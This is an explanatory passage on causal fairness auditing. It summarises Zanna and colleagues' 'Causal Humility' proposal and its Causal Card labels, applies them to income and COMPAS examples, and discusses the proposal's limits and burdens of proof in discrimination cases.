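When an auditor has no experiment, a causal conclusion may depend heavily on assumptions. *Causal Humility*, the October 2026 proposal by Zanna and colleagues, addresses what happens when such a conclusion leaves the technical report and an organisation uses it to justify a decision. It has four requirements:

1. **Disclosure:** state the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
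2. **Contestability:** let others challenge it, and check whether it survives under other defensible models.
3. **Indeterminacy:** accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and say what evidence could help to resolve it.
4. **Proportionality:** match the strength of the claim, and the action taken, to the evidence and to what is at stake.

The Causal Card labels each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. Each claim gets its own label because the same causal diagram may support one conclusion well and another poorly. The card also records how the organisation responded, such as by restricting the system or ordering a further review.

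In the earlier income example, two of the three methods found a direct path from sex to salary, and one of those two found no directed path from race to salary. The third method left most of the relationships unresolved. Zanna and colleagues would let an auditor report that a particular method found no path from race to salary, but not that race has no effect on salary. By the same standard, the earlier finding that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race would be assumption-sensitive at best, because it depends on the causal diagram.

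The proposal does not make weak evidence stronger, and nobody has yet tested whether the cards change what organisations do. It sets no numerical thresholds for the three labels and no general rule for which alternative models are plausible enough to consider. A company that pays for its own audit could therefore choose a narrow set of models and call its conclusion stable. Zanna and colleagues also warn that organisations may play down uncertainty when they want approval and emphasise it when they want to delay a remedy.

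In a disparate-impact case, the claimant has to prove that the practice caused the disparity, so the employer wins if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator can act before causation is proven, for instance by restricting a system while collecting better evidence. Zanna and colleagues accept such precautions when the possible discrimination is serious.
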